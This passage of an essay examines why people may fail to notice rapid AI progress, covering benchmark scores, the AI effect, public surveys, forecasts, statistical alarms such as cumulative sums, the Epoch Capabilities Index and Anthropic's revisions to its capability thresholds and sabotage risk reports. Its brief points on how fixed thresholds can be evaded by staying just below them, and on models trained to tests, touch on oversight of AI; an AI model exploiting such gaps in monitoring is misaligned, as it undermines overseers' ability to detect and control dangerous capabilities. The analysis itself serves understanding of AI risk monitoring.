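The November ARC scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them from the test's makers in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

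Someone who looked only at the newest version of the ARC test each time would have seen what looked like decline, although the models were improving throughout. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 53 percent on the first version in May 2025 and 3 percent on the second. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that leading models scored zero on the preview of the third.

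The ARC-AGI benchmark has changed over time for a good reason. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a fixed set of puzzles becomes less informative as developers train models on similar ones. The old scores remain public, so readers can correct for the change by checking how new models do on the old test.

### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to think that a task requires intelligence until a machine can do it, and then to decide that it doesn't. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, critics said it had only searched huge numbers of moves. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this kind of reaction as a recurring pattern in AI research.

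*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points out that Alan Turing thought people were less inclined to see intelligence in a machine whose behavior they could explain. Experts might therefore explain the intelligence away, which is one reason he wanted ordinary people as judges in the Turing test.

The AI effect looks like a shifting baseline, but it can also be sound reasoning. Before 1997, people could reasonably assume that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be good at many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people learned that chess was a poor test of general ability. It is harder to discount the achievements of 2026 models on the same grounds, because the same model can write software, prove theorems and complete freelance projects.

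Most accounts of the AI effect rely on historical examples, but the psychologists Santoro and Monin ran four experiments, with nearly 5,000 people, on a related effect that they also call the AI effect. In the main test, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 people read an article about advances in AI and the other half read about trees. Everyone then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think AI lacks, such as personality and morality.

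However, readers did not lower their ratings of how essential logic, language and other abilities that AI shares are to being human. The original AI effect would predict such a drop, although it concerns what counts as intelligence, and the experiments asked about being human. The readers had noticed the advances, since a single article changed their other ratings. Santoro and Monin ran the experiments before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and they ask whether people might since have become used to such advances, which a repeat of the experiments could test.

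### One expert's reactions over 14 months

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson works on quantum computing and the theory of computation, where AI has recently solved many long-standing problems. His blog is a date-stamped record of how one well-informed person reacted to this progress.

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson marveled that AI could help a researcher get unstuck on a proof, but thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and Aaronson (2026) discussed it under the heading "Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance". OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October. By November 8, Aaronson explained in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he could no longer write a post about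 every major result.

On November 25 he mentioned a new AI-assisted proof about quantum interactive protocols, in which a powerful but untrusted machine tries to convince a weaker one that an answer is correct. It would have been one of the top results of 2025 in its field, but a few days after it appeared he had to remind himself that it had happened. He also wrote that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, already felt like last week's news. (It *was* last week's news, since he had heard about it the previous Friday.)

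This is the best direct evidence of a moving standard for AI progress, but it concerns individual results. Aaronson's alarm about the whole trend had grown, although habituation should have made him calmer. In the same post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he compares the past week to the beginning of a singularity, a point at which AI progress escapes human control or understanding. In the moving-baseline model, alarm keeps rising for long only if growth speeds up, which is roughly what happened in mathematics that autumn.

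Forgetting one result in a crowded week may have little to do with shifting baselines. A newspaper reader might forget a bank robbery reported on the day a war began without coming to think of bank robberies as normal. Aaronson is also one person, and his blog's readers enjoy strong reactions.

Even experts can struggle to judge what the new proofs contain. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reported that almost none of the 372 results had been understood by anyone yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years toward one of them, and found the text read as if its writer were on psychedelics. Many of the results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People can therefore know that a theorem is true long before they understand how it was proved.

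### Reasons to dismiss a result

Some people deny that AI has solved these problems at all. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, complains that they seize on trivial flaws, such as unused lines of Lean code, and that their claims then go viral. He does not say how many people do this, so we cannot tell from his complaint how common such denial is.

Self-interest could lead people to misjudge AI even without habituation or a moving standard. A mathematician whose specialty a machine has just overtaken, or an illustrator who is losing clients, may not want to believe that AI is as good as its makers say. The makers, in turn, have an interest in high expectations, which help them sell products and raise money.

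Reasoned distrust might also explain some of the denial. Before 2026, mathematicians had seen many announced solutions to famous problems fail. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an attempt on his own conjecture that turned out to contain an error. Because such announcements were rarely correct, doubting a new one was sensible. A computer-checked proof is much stronger evidence than an announcement, so the old success rate does not apply to it. Someone who keeps using that rate makes the same mistake as an officer who judges a force of 3,200 by the record of exercises with 1,000 soldiers.

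### Models that most people never try

Companies release models in quick succession, often with only a small change in the version number. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and, in November, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. A user who judged the pace of AI progress by the version numbers would have underestimated it.

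A user might also miss the difference between an older model and a newer one in practice. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes probably got good answers from last year's model, and this year's answers look much the same. This resembles change blindness, but only by analogy, because nobody appears to have tested whether users notice when one model replaces another in ordinary use.

Most people were not in a position to notice AI progress. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults that February, found that 51 percent did not use chatbots and only 24 percent used them every day. Six percent used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through paid plans. The Next Web (2026) reported that 60 percent of those who did not use chatbots said they were not interested. A person who has never tried a chatbot cannot be habituated to it.

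Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that most people were already "pretty used to" remarkable AI, and that wonders become routine and then a minimum requirement. His position gave him an interest in presenting rapid change as easy to live with. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in a reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that busy people take a few easy benefits and mostly ignore the rest. Although he writes about AI for a living, he had not yet found time to learn everything the latest models could do.

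Neither offers measurements, but the figures on AI use favor Mowshowitz's explanation for the general public. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people have got used to AI, heavy users should be the least impressed by a new model, whereas if people have not looked, those who use AI least should know least about what has changed and be surprised by a good demonstration.

### Warnings from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

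AI companies and researchers have warned about AI several times without a disaster following, so the public might have learned to discount their warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it for things like producing fake news. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The warning was close to a false alarm, though OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution and never predicted a particular event.

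The warnings of 2023 are harder to evaluate. In March an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither gave a date for a disaster, so three years without one do not make either a false alarm, although people may well remember them that way.

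In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organizations that could use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's warning was therefore at least partly right. A lack of attacks would not show that it was false, because the precautions may have prevented them.

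If GPT-2 counts as a false alarm and Mythos Preview as a real one, the even prior used earlier gives a 1/2 chance that the next such warning is real. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they do show that people had little reason, based on the public record, to stop listening to these warnings.

The response to warnings about AI does not appear to have weakened. In 2019 the news about GPT-2 mainly interested people who already followed AI. The 2023 letter collected tens of thousands of signatures, and by 2026 outside organizations were changing their software because of a warning about one model. But AI also became far better known over those seven years, so the response could have grown even if a cry-wolf effect made it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

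A fair test would have to measure trust in the warnings themselves. The closest figure in Pew's February survey is the 59 percent of Americans who had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. But someone who distrusts a company might take its warnings either more or less seriously.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people often see signs of danger but are afraid of looking foolish if they react alone. By this explanation, people can fail to react to a threat without misperceiving it.

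Yudkowsky argues that the main use of a fire alarm is to let everyone know that it is socially acceptable to leave. His main evidence is a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where people were filling out a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He thinks no event will serve as a fire alarm for AI, because each advance can be explained as something less than real AI.

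After an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) quoted Brian Jackson, a research director at a technology consultancy, as saying that the incident did not prove AI had become an independent intelligence. Jackson may well have been right, but Yudkowsky argues that a careful person can say something similar after almost any event, so people who wait for one that settles the matter may wait until it is too late.

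Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument has held up less well as a claim about *expressing* alarm. The organizers of the 2023 extinction statement wanted it to create common knowledge that many experts took the risk seriously, which is very close to the purpose Yudkowsky gives a fire alarm. Since then, executives, scientists and heads of government have talked about the risk in public. The argument may still hold for action that requires sacrifice, since companies have kept building more capable systems. But they have commercial reasons to continue, which would apply even if nobody feared looking foolish.

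The smoke experiment also suggests why a survey might miss the problem. People answering an anonymous questionnaire are not sitting beside others who seem unconcerned, as the participants were with the actors, so they may report worries they would not mention at work. High concern in surveys is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, but it counts against the idea that people fail to notice the danger.

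### Public concern since 2021

Long-running surveys with comparable questions about AI are rare, as Our World in Data notes. In one of the best, Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

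| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

The overall figure has barely changed since 2023, although AI has become far more capable over those three years. A shifting baseline could produce this pattern. The timing of the earlier rise also fits, because a sudden burst of news moved opinion. Survey dates from Pew Research Center (2026) place the rise between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, when ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4 and both public warnings appeared.

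But the question is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The question also does not ask about AI's capabilities. The Next Web reports that 73 percent of AI experts but only 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, so the people who know AI best are not the most worried.

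The flat total also combines two opposite trends. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group is the closest thing in these surveys to a weakening response, but that group did not become less worried in general. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 69 to 72 percent between 2024 and 2026. Younger adults also use chatbots more than older ones, so if exposure dulled concern, their concern should have fallen first.

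(Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, as Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out. The later rise does not depend on that year.)

Polls show growing concern about specific dangers of AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Gallup (2026) found a rise from 73 to 79 percent in one year on a similar question. YouGov found that, compared with March 2025, more Americans worried about AI ending the human race, but fewer expected it to cut jobs in their own industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

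People's image of AI has also changed. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyzed 12,000 metaphors that Americans used for AI and found substantial shifts within a year and a half. This suggests that the public had not simply stopped paying attention.

Many people also want the government to act. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, introducing a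 bill to outlaw superintelligent AI (Reason magazine).

These surveys are strong evidence that the public has not become indifferent to AI. They are weaker evidence that people see how fast it is improving, because someone can think AI is moving too fast with only a vague idea of what it can do.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts come closer to measuring perceived progress, because forecasters must commit to a figure or a date. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how AI would do on several tests by mid-2022. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their predictions with the results. They expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50.3 percent. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. But AI improved more slowly than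 they expected at recognizing images altered to fool it.

Other forecasts were too optimistic about AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employed radiologists in large numbers well after 2021. A few well-known forecasts cannot show a general bias, since people tend to remember the ones that went badly wrong.

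A recent, extreme example of underestimating AI progress comes from mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts a dinner on November 19, 2026, at which someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things, and the next morning he woke up to news of the proof.

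Forecasts can underestimate the pace of progress because people misjudge exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, found that people who extend a rapidly growing series by intuition fall far short of the correct values. Suppose a test score starts at 2.5 percent and doubles every three months. Someone who sees it rise to 5 percent in the first quarter, and expects another 2.5 points each quarter, would predict 12.5 percent after a year, but the score would reach 40 percent. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by roughly that much in a year, although not at a steady rate.

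Someone who misjudges growth should keep being surprised, usually by more each time, while someone whose baseline moves quickly should find each new result fairly normal. The dinner guest and Aaronson's increasingly excited posts fit misjudged growth better.

People who are surprised can also correct their forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from this 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, whereas a survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060.

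The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who regularly interviews AI researchers, changed his forecast more recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

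Patel follows AI news far more closely than most people, so repetition should have dulled his response more than theirs. He reacted anyway, perhaps because mathematics gave him something definite to compare with his earlier expectations. One person's change of mind is weak evidence about others, especially since commentators who change their minds are more likely to write about it. The new forecasts may also be wrong, in which case Patel and the surveyed researchers noticed the progress but overestimated what would follow.

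Researchers could test this directly by asking people what share of the projects in the Remote Labor Index AI could complete a year ago and what share it can complete now. Someone who answered 3 percent for both dates would have missed the improvement. Someone who answered 40 percent for both would know what AI can do now but have forgotten that it could do much less a year ago, which is a shifting baseline. People who gave roughly the right figures and were still unconcerned would have noticed the change and accepted it, for good or bad reasons. Having half the participants answer in front of colleagues would also help test Yudkowsky's explanation. If it is right, they would express less alarm than those who answered alone.

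## Fixed reference points and rate-of-change alerts

An alarm that depends on what people consider normal will shift as their sense of normal shifts. One defense is a *fixed reference point*, a standard set on a stated date and not updated in light of later experience. Another is a *rate-of-change alert*, which goes off when a quantity changes quickly, whatever its level. Factories have used fixed standards since the 1920s to catch machines drifting out of adjustment, so the statistics behind them are well understood.

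### Four alarms on the same reading

Suppose an instrument gives one reading a month. Zero is the average at a stated date, and the unit is one standard deviation of the usual random variation. The reading then begins to rise by 0.1 a month. If we ignore the random variation for now, the reading is 0.1 in month 1, 0.2 in month 2 and so on.

An alarm set to sound when a single reading is 3 above the fixed zero goes off in month 30. If the alarm instead measures from a baseline that moves 20 percent of the way toward the current reading each month, the gap between the reading and the baseline settles at 0.5 and the alarm never goes off.

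A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over a fixed standard. Each month the user subtracts an allowance *k* from the reading $x_t$, adds the result to a running total, and sets the total back to zero if it would be negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit *h*. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, the first five readings add nothing. From month 6, the total runs 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.1, 2.8, 3.6 and then 4.5. The alarm sounds in month 14, when the reading is only 1.4.

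The table compares these alarms with a rate-of-change alert that sounds if the reading rises by more than 0.5 in a month. The last column is for a reading that jumps from 0 to 2 in month 1 and stays there.

| Alarm | Rise of 0.1 a month | Rise of 1 a month | Lasting jump to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 above a moving baseline | Never | Month 5 | Never |
| 3 above a fixed baseline | Month 30 | Month 3 | Never |
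| Rate-of-change alert | Never | Every month | Month 1 only |
| Cumulative sum | Month 14 | Month 3 | Month 3 |

The border exercises grow by 5 percent a month and the counts have an error of about 10 percent, so growth is much faster than 0.1 standard deviations a month. With counts measured on a logarithmic scale from the January figure of 1,000, a cumulative-sum alarm would sound in June, at about 1,280 soldiers, and a single-reading alarm set at 3 standard deviations would sound in August, at about 1,410. Either alarm would give more than a year's notice that the exercises were growing, but not that an attack was coming.

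### Noise and false alarms

Random variation can set off an alarm when nothing has changed. Engineers measure how often this happens by the *average run length*, which the statistics software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a chart signals a problem. It should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. For a chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the average, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 readings between false alarms. An alarm that responds only to rises gives half as many false alarms, about one every 741 readings, or one every 62 years with monthly data.

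The next table shows the tradeoff for the cumulative sum. The false-alarm figures are approximate and assume that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from month to month.

| Limit | Alarm sounds if the reading rises by 0.1 a month, without noise | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 11 | 3 years |
| 3 | Month 13 | 10 years |
| 4 | Month 14 | 28 years |
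| 5 | Month 15 | 78 years |

Lowering the limit from 4 to 2 triggers the alarm three months earlier but makes false alarms about nine times as frequent. Raising it to 5 delays the alarm by only one month. At that limit, the chart would give fewer false alarms than the single-reading alarm and, without noise, still sound 15 months earlier.

Noise reduces the cumulative sum's advantage, because one unusually high reading can set off the single-reading alarm. The cumulative sum with a limit of 4 has at least a 57 percent chance of sounding by month 14, compared with 23 percent for the single-reading alarm. By month 19, the single-reading alarm's chance is more than 50 percent.

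An office that watches many indicators will get false alarms far more often than one that watches a single indicator. If it tracks 50 independent indicators, each with a cumulative sum and a limit of 4, it should expect a false alarm about every seven months. Military activity also varies by season, so a fixed standard for October should come from earlier Octobers. Otherwise, several busy months in a row could add up to an alarm every autumn.

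### Growth below the limit of a rate alert

A rate-of-change alert never sounds if growth stays below its limit. With a limit of 0.5 a month, a reading that rose by 0.4 a month would reach 24 in five years without setting it off. Lowering the limit helps little when the data are noisy. The difference between two neighboring readings has a standard deviation of 1.4, which hides a monthly rise of 0.1. Fitting a line through many months of readings works better, but a slope of 0.1 takes nearly two years to reach three standard errors above zero.

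Steady fast growth causes the opposite problem, because it sets off a rate-of-change alert every month. Users learn nothing new from the alert after the first few times, and they may come to ignore it or raise the limit, as hospital staff do with alarms that sound all day.

A rate-of-change alert tends to miss the same slow growth that a person with a moving baseline misses. It is still useful for detecting sudden jumps, and for monitoring quantities where nobody knows what level is dangerous.

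### Yes-or-no displays

Even a record with a fixed baseline may not impress viewers. Liu and colleagues tested whether the form of the display matters in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They showed people either a graph of a fictional town's winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more.

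The average difference was 0.40 standard deviations across experiments with 799 people. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person in the lake group would have given a higher rating than about 66 percent of the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that people who saw the lake record even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The results were similar with real data.

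A lost tradition of skating may also affect people more than a temperature graph, and a yes-or-no record is easier to read. The researchers propose another cause, that such records create an illusion of a sudden shift. In a follow-up with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a point where the pattern changed, and they agreed more about when it was. This fits the slow-fade experiments, in which viewers found sudden changes much more easily than gradual ones.

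But people who see more change don't necessarily judge it more accurately. If yes-or-no records also made people see a trend in a town with a stable climate, the records would lower their criterion for reporting change without improving their sensitivity to it. The participants also saw the whole history at once, while officers at the border get one report a month and have to look up the earlier ones.

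The border log could have a column for whether the exercise exceeded 1,500 soldiers. Apart from counting errors, the entries would be "no" from January to September and "yes" from October on. The entry would be "yes" for both 1,600 soldiers and 3,000, so the log would also need the actual numbers, or further columns for 2,000 and 2,500.

### Climate normals and intelligence baselines

Meteorologists use both fixed and updated baselines. The World Meteorological Organization's climate normals are 30-year averages, which weather services recalculate every ten years. The current ones cover 1991–2020. The organization also keeps the averages for 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for measuring long-term change.

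Suppose a place warms steadily by 0.03°C a year. In 2026 it would be about 0.6°C above the current normal and 1.5°C above the fixed reference. A farmer choosing a crop needs the first figure, because it describes the climate the crop will face, while the second shows how far the climate has moved. When the normals next move forward by ten years, the first figure will drop by 0.3°C even though the weather has not changed.

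Intelligence services can do something similar by writing a dated description of an ordinary month and listing in advance the events that would point to war. The evidence on whether this works is mixed and comes from a few cases. A fixed document helped the sergeant in Unit 8200 recognize the danger in Hamas's drills. But Israel's focus on Egypt's airfields in 1973 and Southern Command's worst-case scenario in 2023 were also fixed standards, and both misled the people who relied on them.

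Fixing a standard stops it from drifting but does not correct it if it was wrong at the start. Basing the standard on what the adversary could do, such as take the crossing with 3,000 soldiers, is therefore safer than basing it on what the adversary usually does.

### A common scale for AI models

AI tests are hard to use as fixed reference points because models outgrow them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, tries to solve this by placing models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a test with difficulty *D* as

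$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because many models take several of the same tests, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together and add harder tests without starting a new scale. Two models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

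The formula also shows why a single fixed test stops being useful. The first ARC-AGI test has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should go from 48 to 72 percent on it, but the same five-point gain from 169 to 174 should raise the score only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent. Models can move through a test's useful range quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, Anthropic's models went from below 10 percent to 88 percent within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

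*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the original method, proposes using such a scale to detect rapid acceleration, for instance if AI begins to automate AI research. A test came in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI had already fitted a trend to data from September 1, in which the best score rose by 14 points a year. That trend predicted 168.0 for November 12, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

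The record was therefore about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, but at the edge of the expected range. An alarm set at the top of that range would also go off by chance about once every two or three years, even if the trend held. This assumes that records continue at the pace of September 2024 to June 2026, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, set 13 of them. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the result just one data point.

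The choice of trend matters more than the six points. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. If that trend had continued, it would have reached about 146 by November 2026, 28 points below the record. Progress that looks slightly faster than the updated trend is far faster than the old one. If someone refits the trend every year and checks only whether the newest model is above it, their baseline moves even though the scale is fixed.

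An alarm tied to the old trend could have sounded more than a year before Epoch AI published its finding of an acceleration in April 2026. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, above the old trend's upper limit of about 139 for that month. This comparison relies on hindsight, because the scale did not yet exist in 2024 and the old trend includes models released as late as February 2025.

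A rate-of-change alert on this scale could also fail to trigger during very rapid growth. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points roughly corresponded, when the index was launched, to a doubling of the length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that still holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that the length of tasks AI can complete grows about sevenfold each year.

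### Revised scores and gaming

The index is less fixed than a thermometer because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. A model's score can change when other models or tests enter the data, and even the two models that set the scale may get new values. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter gives it 169. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method shortly before the newsletter, though it says the change moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average.

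A three-point revision is half of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend, and the trend was calculated with the older method. A fair comparison would recalculate both with the same method. Epoch AI makes this easier by stating the date of its data and letting readers download it.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, in which case the index overestimates what those models can do. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, which helps it avoid relying on developers' best results but does not remove this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The models may have been trained for the tests, or office work may require abilities the tests do not cover.

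An army can also evade an alarm if it knows the threshold, for example by sending 1,950 soldiers when the border post reacts to 2,000. A cumulative sum makes this harder. A reading held at 2.9 would never set off a single-reading alarm at 3, but it would push the total past 4 in the second month. The army could still avoid detection by keeping its readings under the allowance. Keeping some of the thresholds secret would help, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone has moved them.

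### Capability thresholds at Anthropic

Some AI companies have set fixed reference points by saying in advance which abilities would require stronger precautions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that the older policy paired capability levels with the safety and security measures each would require, and that it committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not keep risk acceptable.

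Anthropic later changed both the thresholds and the response. The table draws on the history published by Anthropic (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The interval between evaluations goes from three months to six |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits the one for AI research in two |
| May 2025 | The security standard excludes more kinds of insider threat |
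| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the threshold for AI research |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

The new threshold of March 2025 tightened the policy by covering a danger it had not separately addressed, but the longer interval loosened it. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late and concluded that more time would prevent rushed, poorer work. That is reasonable, but at the pace of progress since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 7 points in six months, compared with 3.5 in three.

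In April 2026, Anthropic clarified what it meant by AI that doubles the rate of progress. The phrase could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities as a whole, and Anthropic said it meant the second. This will probably happen later than the first, because progress also depends on computing power, but Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

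The February rewrite is the clearest case of a changed response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, though he thinks dropping a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it silently. Anthropic said the rewrite kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic says it remains free to pause, which is weaker than committing to pause.

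Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the AI research thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Loosening a threshold as models approach it would resemble NASA's changing limits for O-ring damage, but the timing alone does not show that this was the reason for the rewrite. Anthropic had already raised the difficulty with an earlier model, and it responded by promising sabotage risk reports for all later models that were clearly more capable.

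Anthropic publishes old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and, for most revisions, a copy with the changes marked, so readers don't have to rely on memory to see what changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also contains a changelog. Anyone can therefore judge a new model by the 2023 thresholds, even though the company no longer does.

### Overriding or updating a preset trigger

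A leader can know that a trigger has been reached and still decide not to act. Suppose the general in the border example promises in January to call up reserves for any exercise of more than 2,000 soldiers. The first exercise that large comes in April of the second year, with about 2,080. By then the general has seen 15 harmless exercises, and the last was only about 100 soldiers smaller, so 2,080 seems normal. Because the trigger is fixed, somebody will ask whether to call up reserves, but the general may still judge the exercise against a moving baseline of recent ones.

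If the general kept the promise, the first nine call-ups would be false alarms and the tenth would be for the attack. At $2 million each, the ten call-ups would cost $20 million and save $40 million. But after four or five false alarms, the general would be tempted to raise the trigger to 2,500.

Raising the trigger would sometimes be right. If the neighbor had moved a garrison to the border permanently, the old trigger would go off every month and the officers would learn nothing from it. The general should then be able to point to the new garrison, or to other evidence of what the soldiers are for. Several months of exercises above 2,000 is a poor reason, because it would justify raising the trigger after any slow build-up.

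A few rules could make bad overrides less likely, though there is little direct evidence of how well they work in warning offices. The general could have to write down the reason for an override and its expiry date, and get the agreement of someone who does not pay for the call-up. The log could keep the 2,000 line next to any new one. The automatic response could also be something cheaper than a full call-up, such as canceling leave and waking the gun crews, so that the general has less to gain by overriding it.
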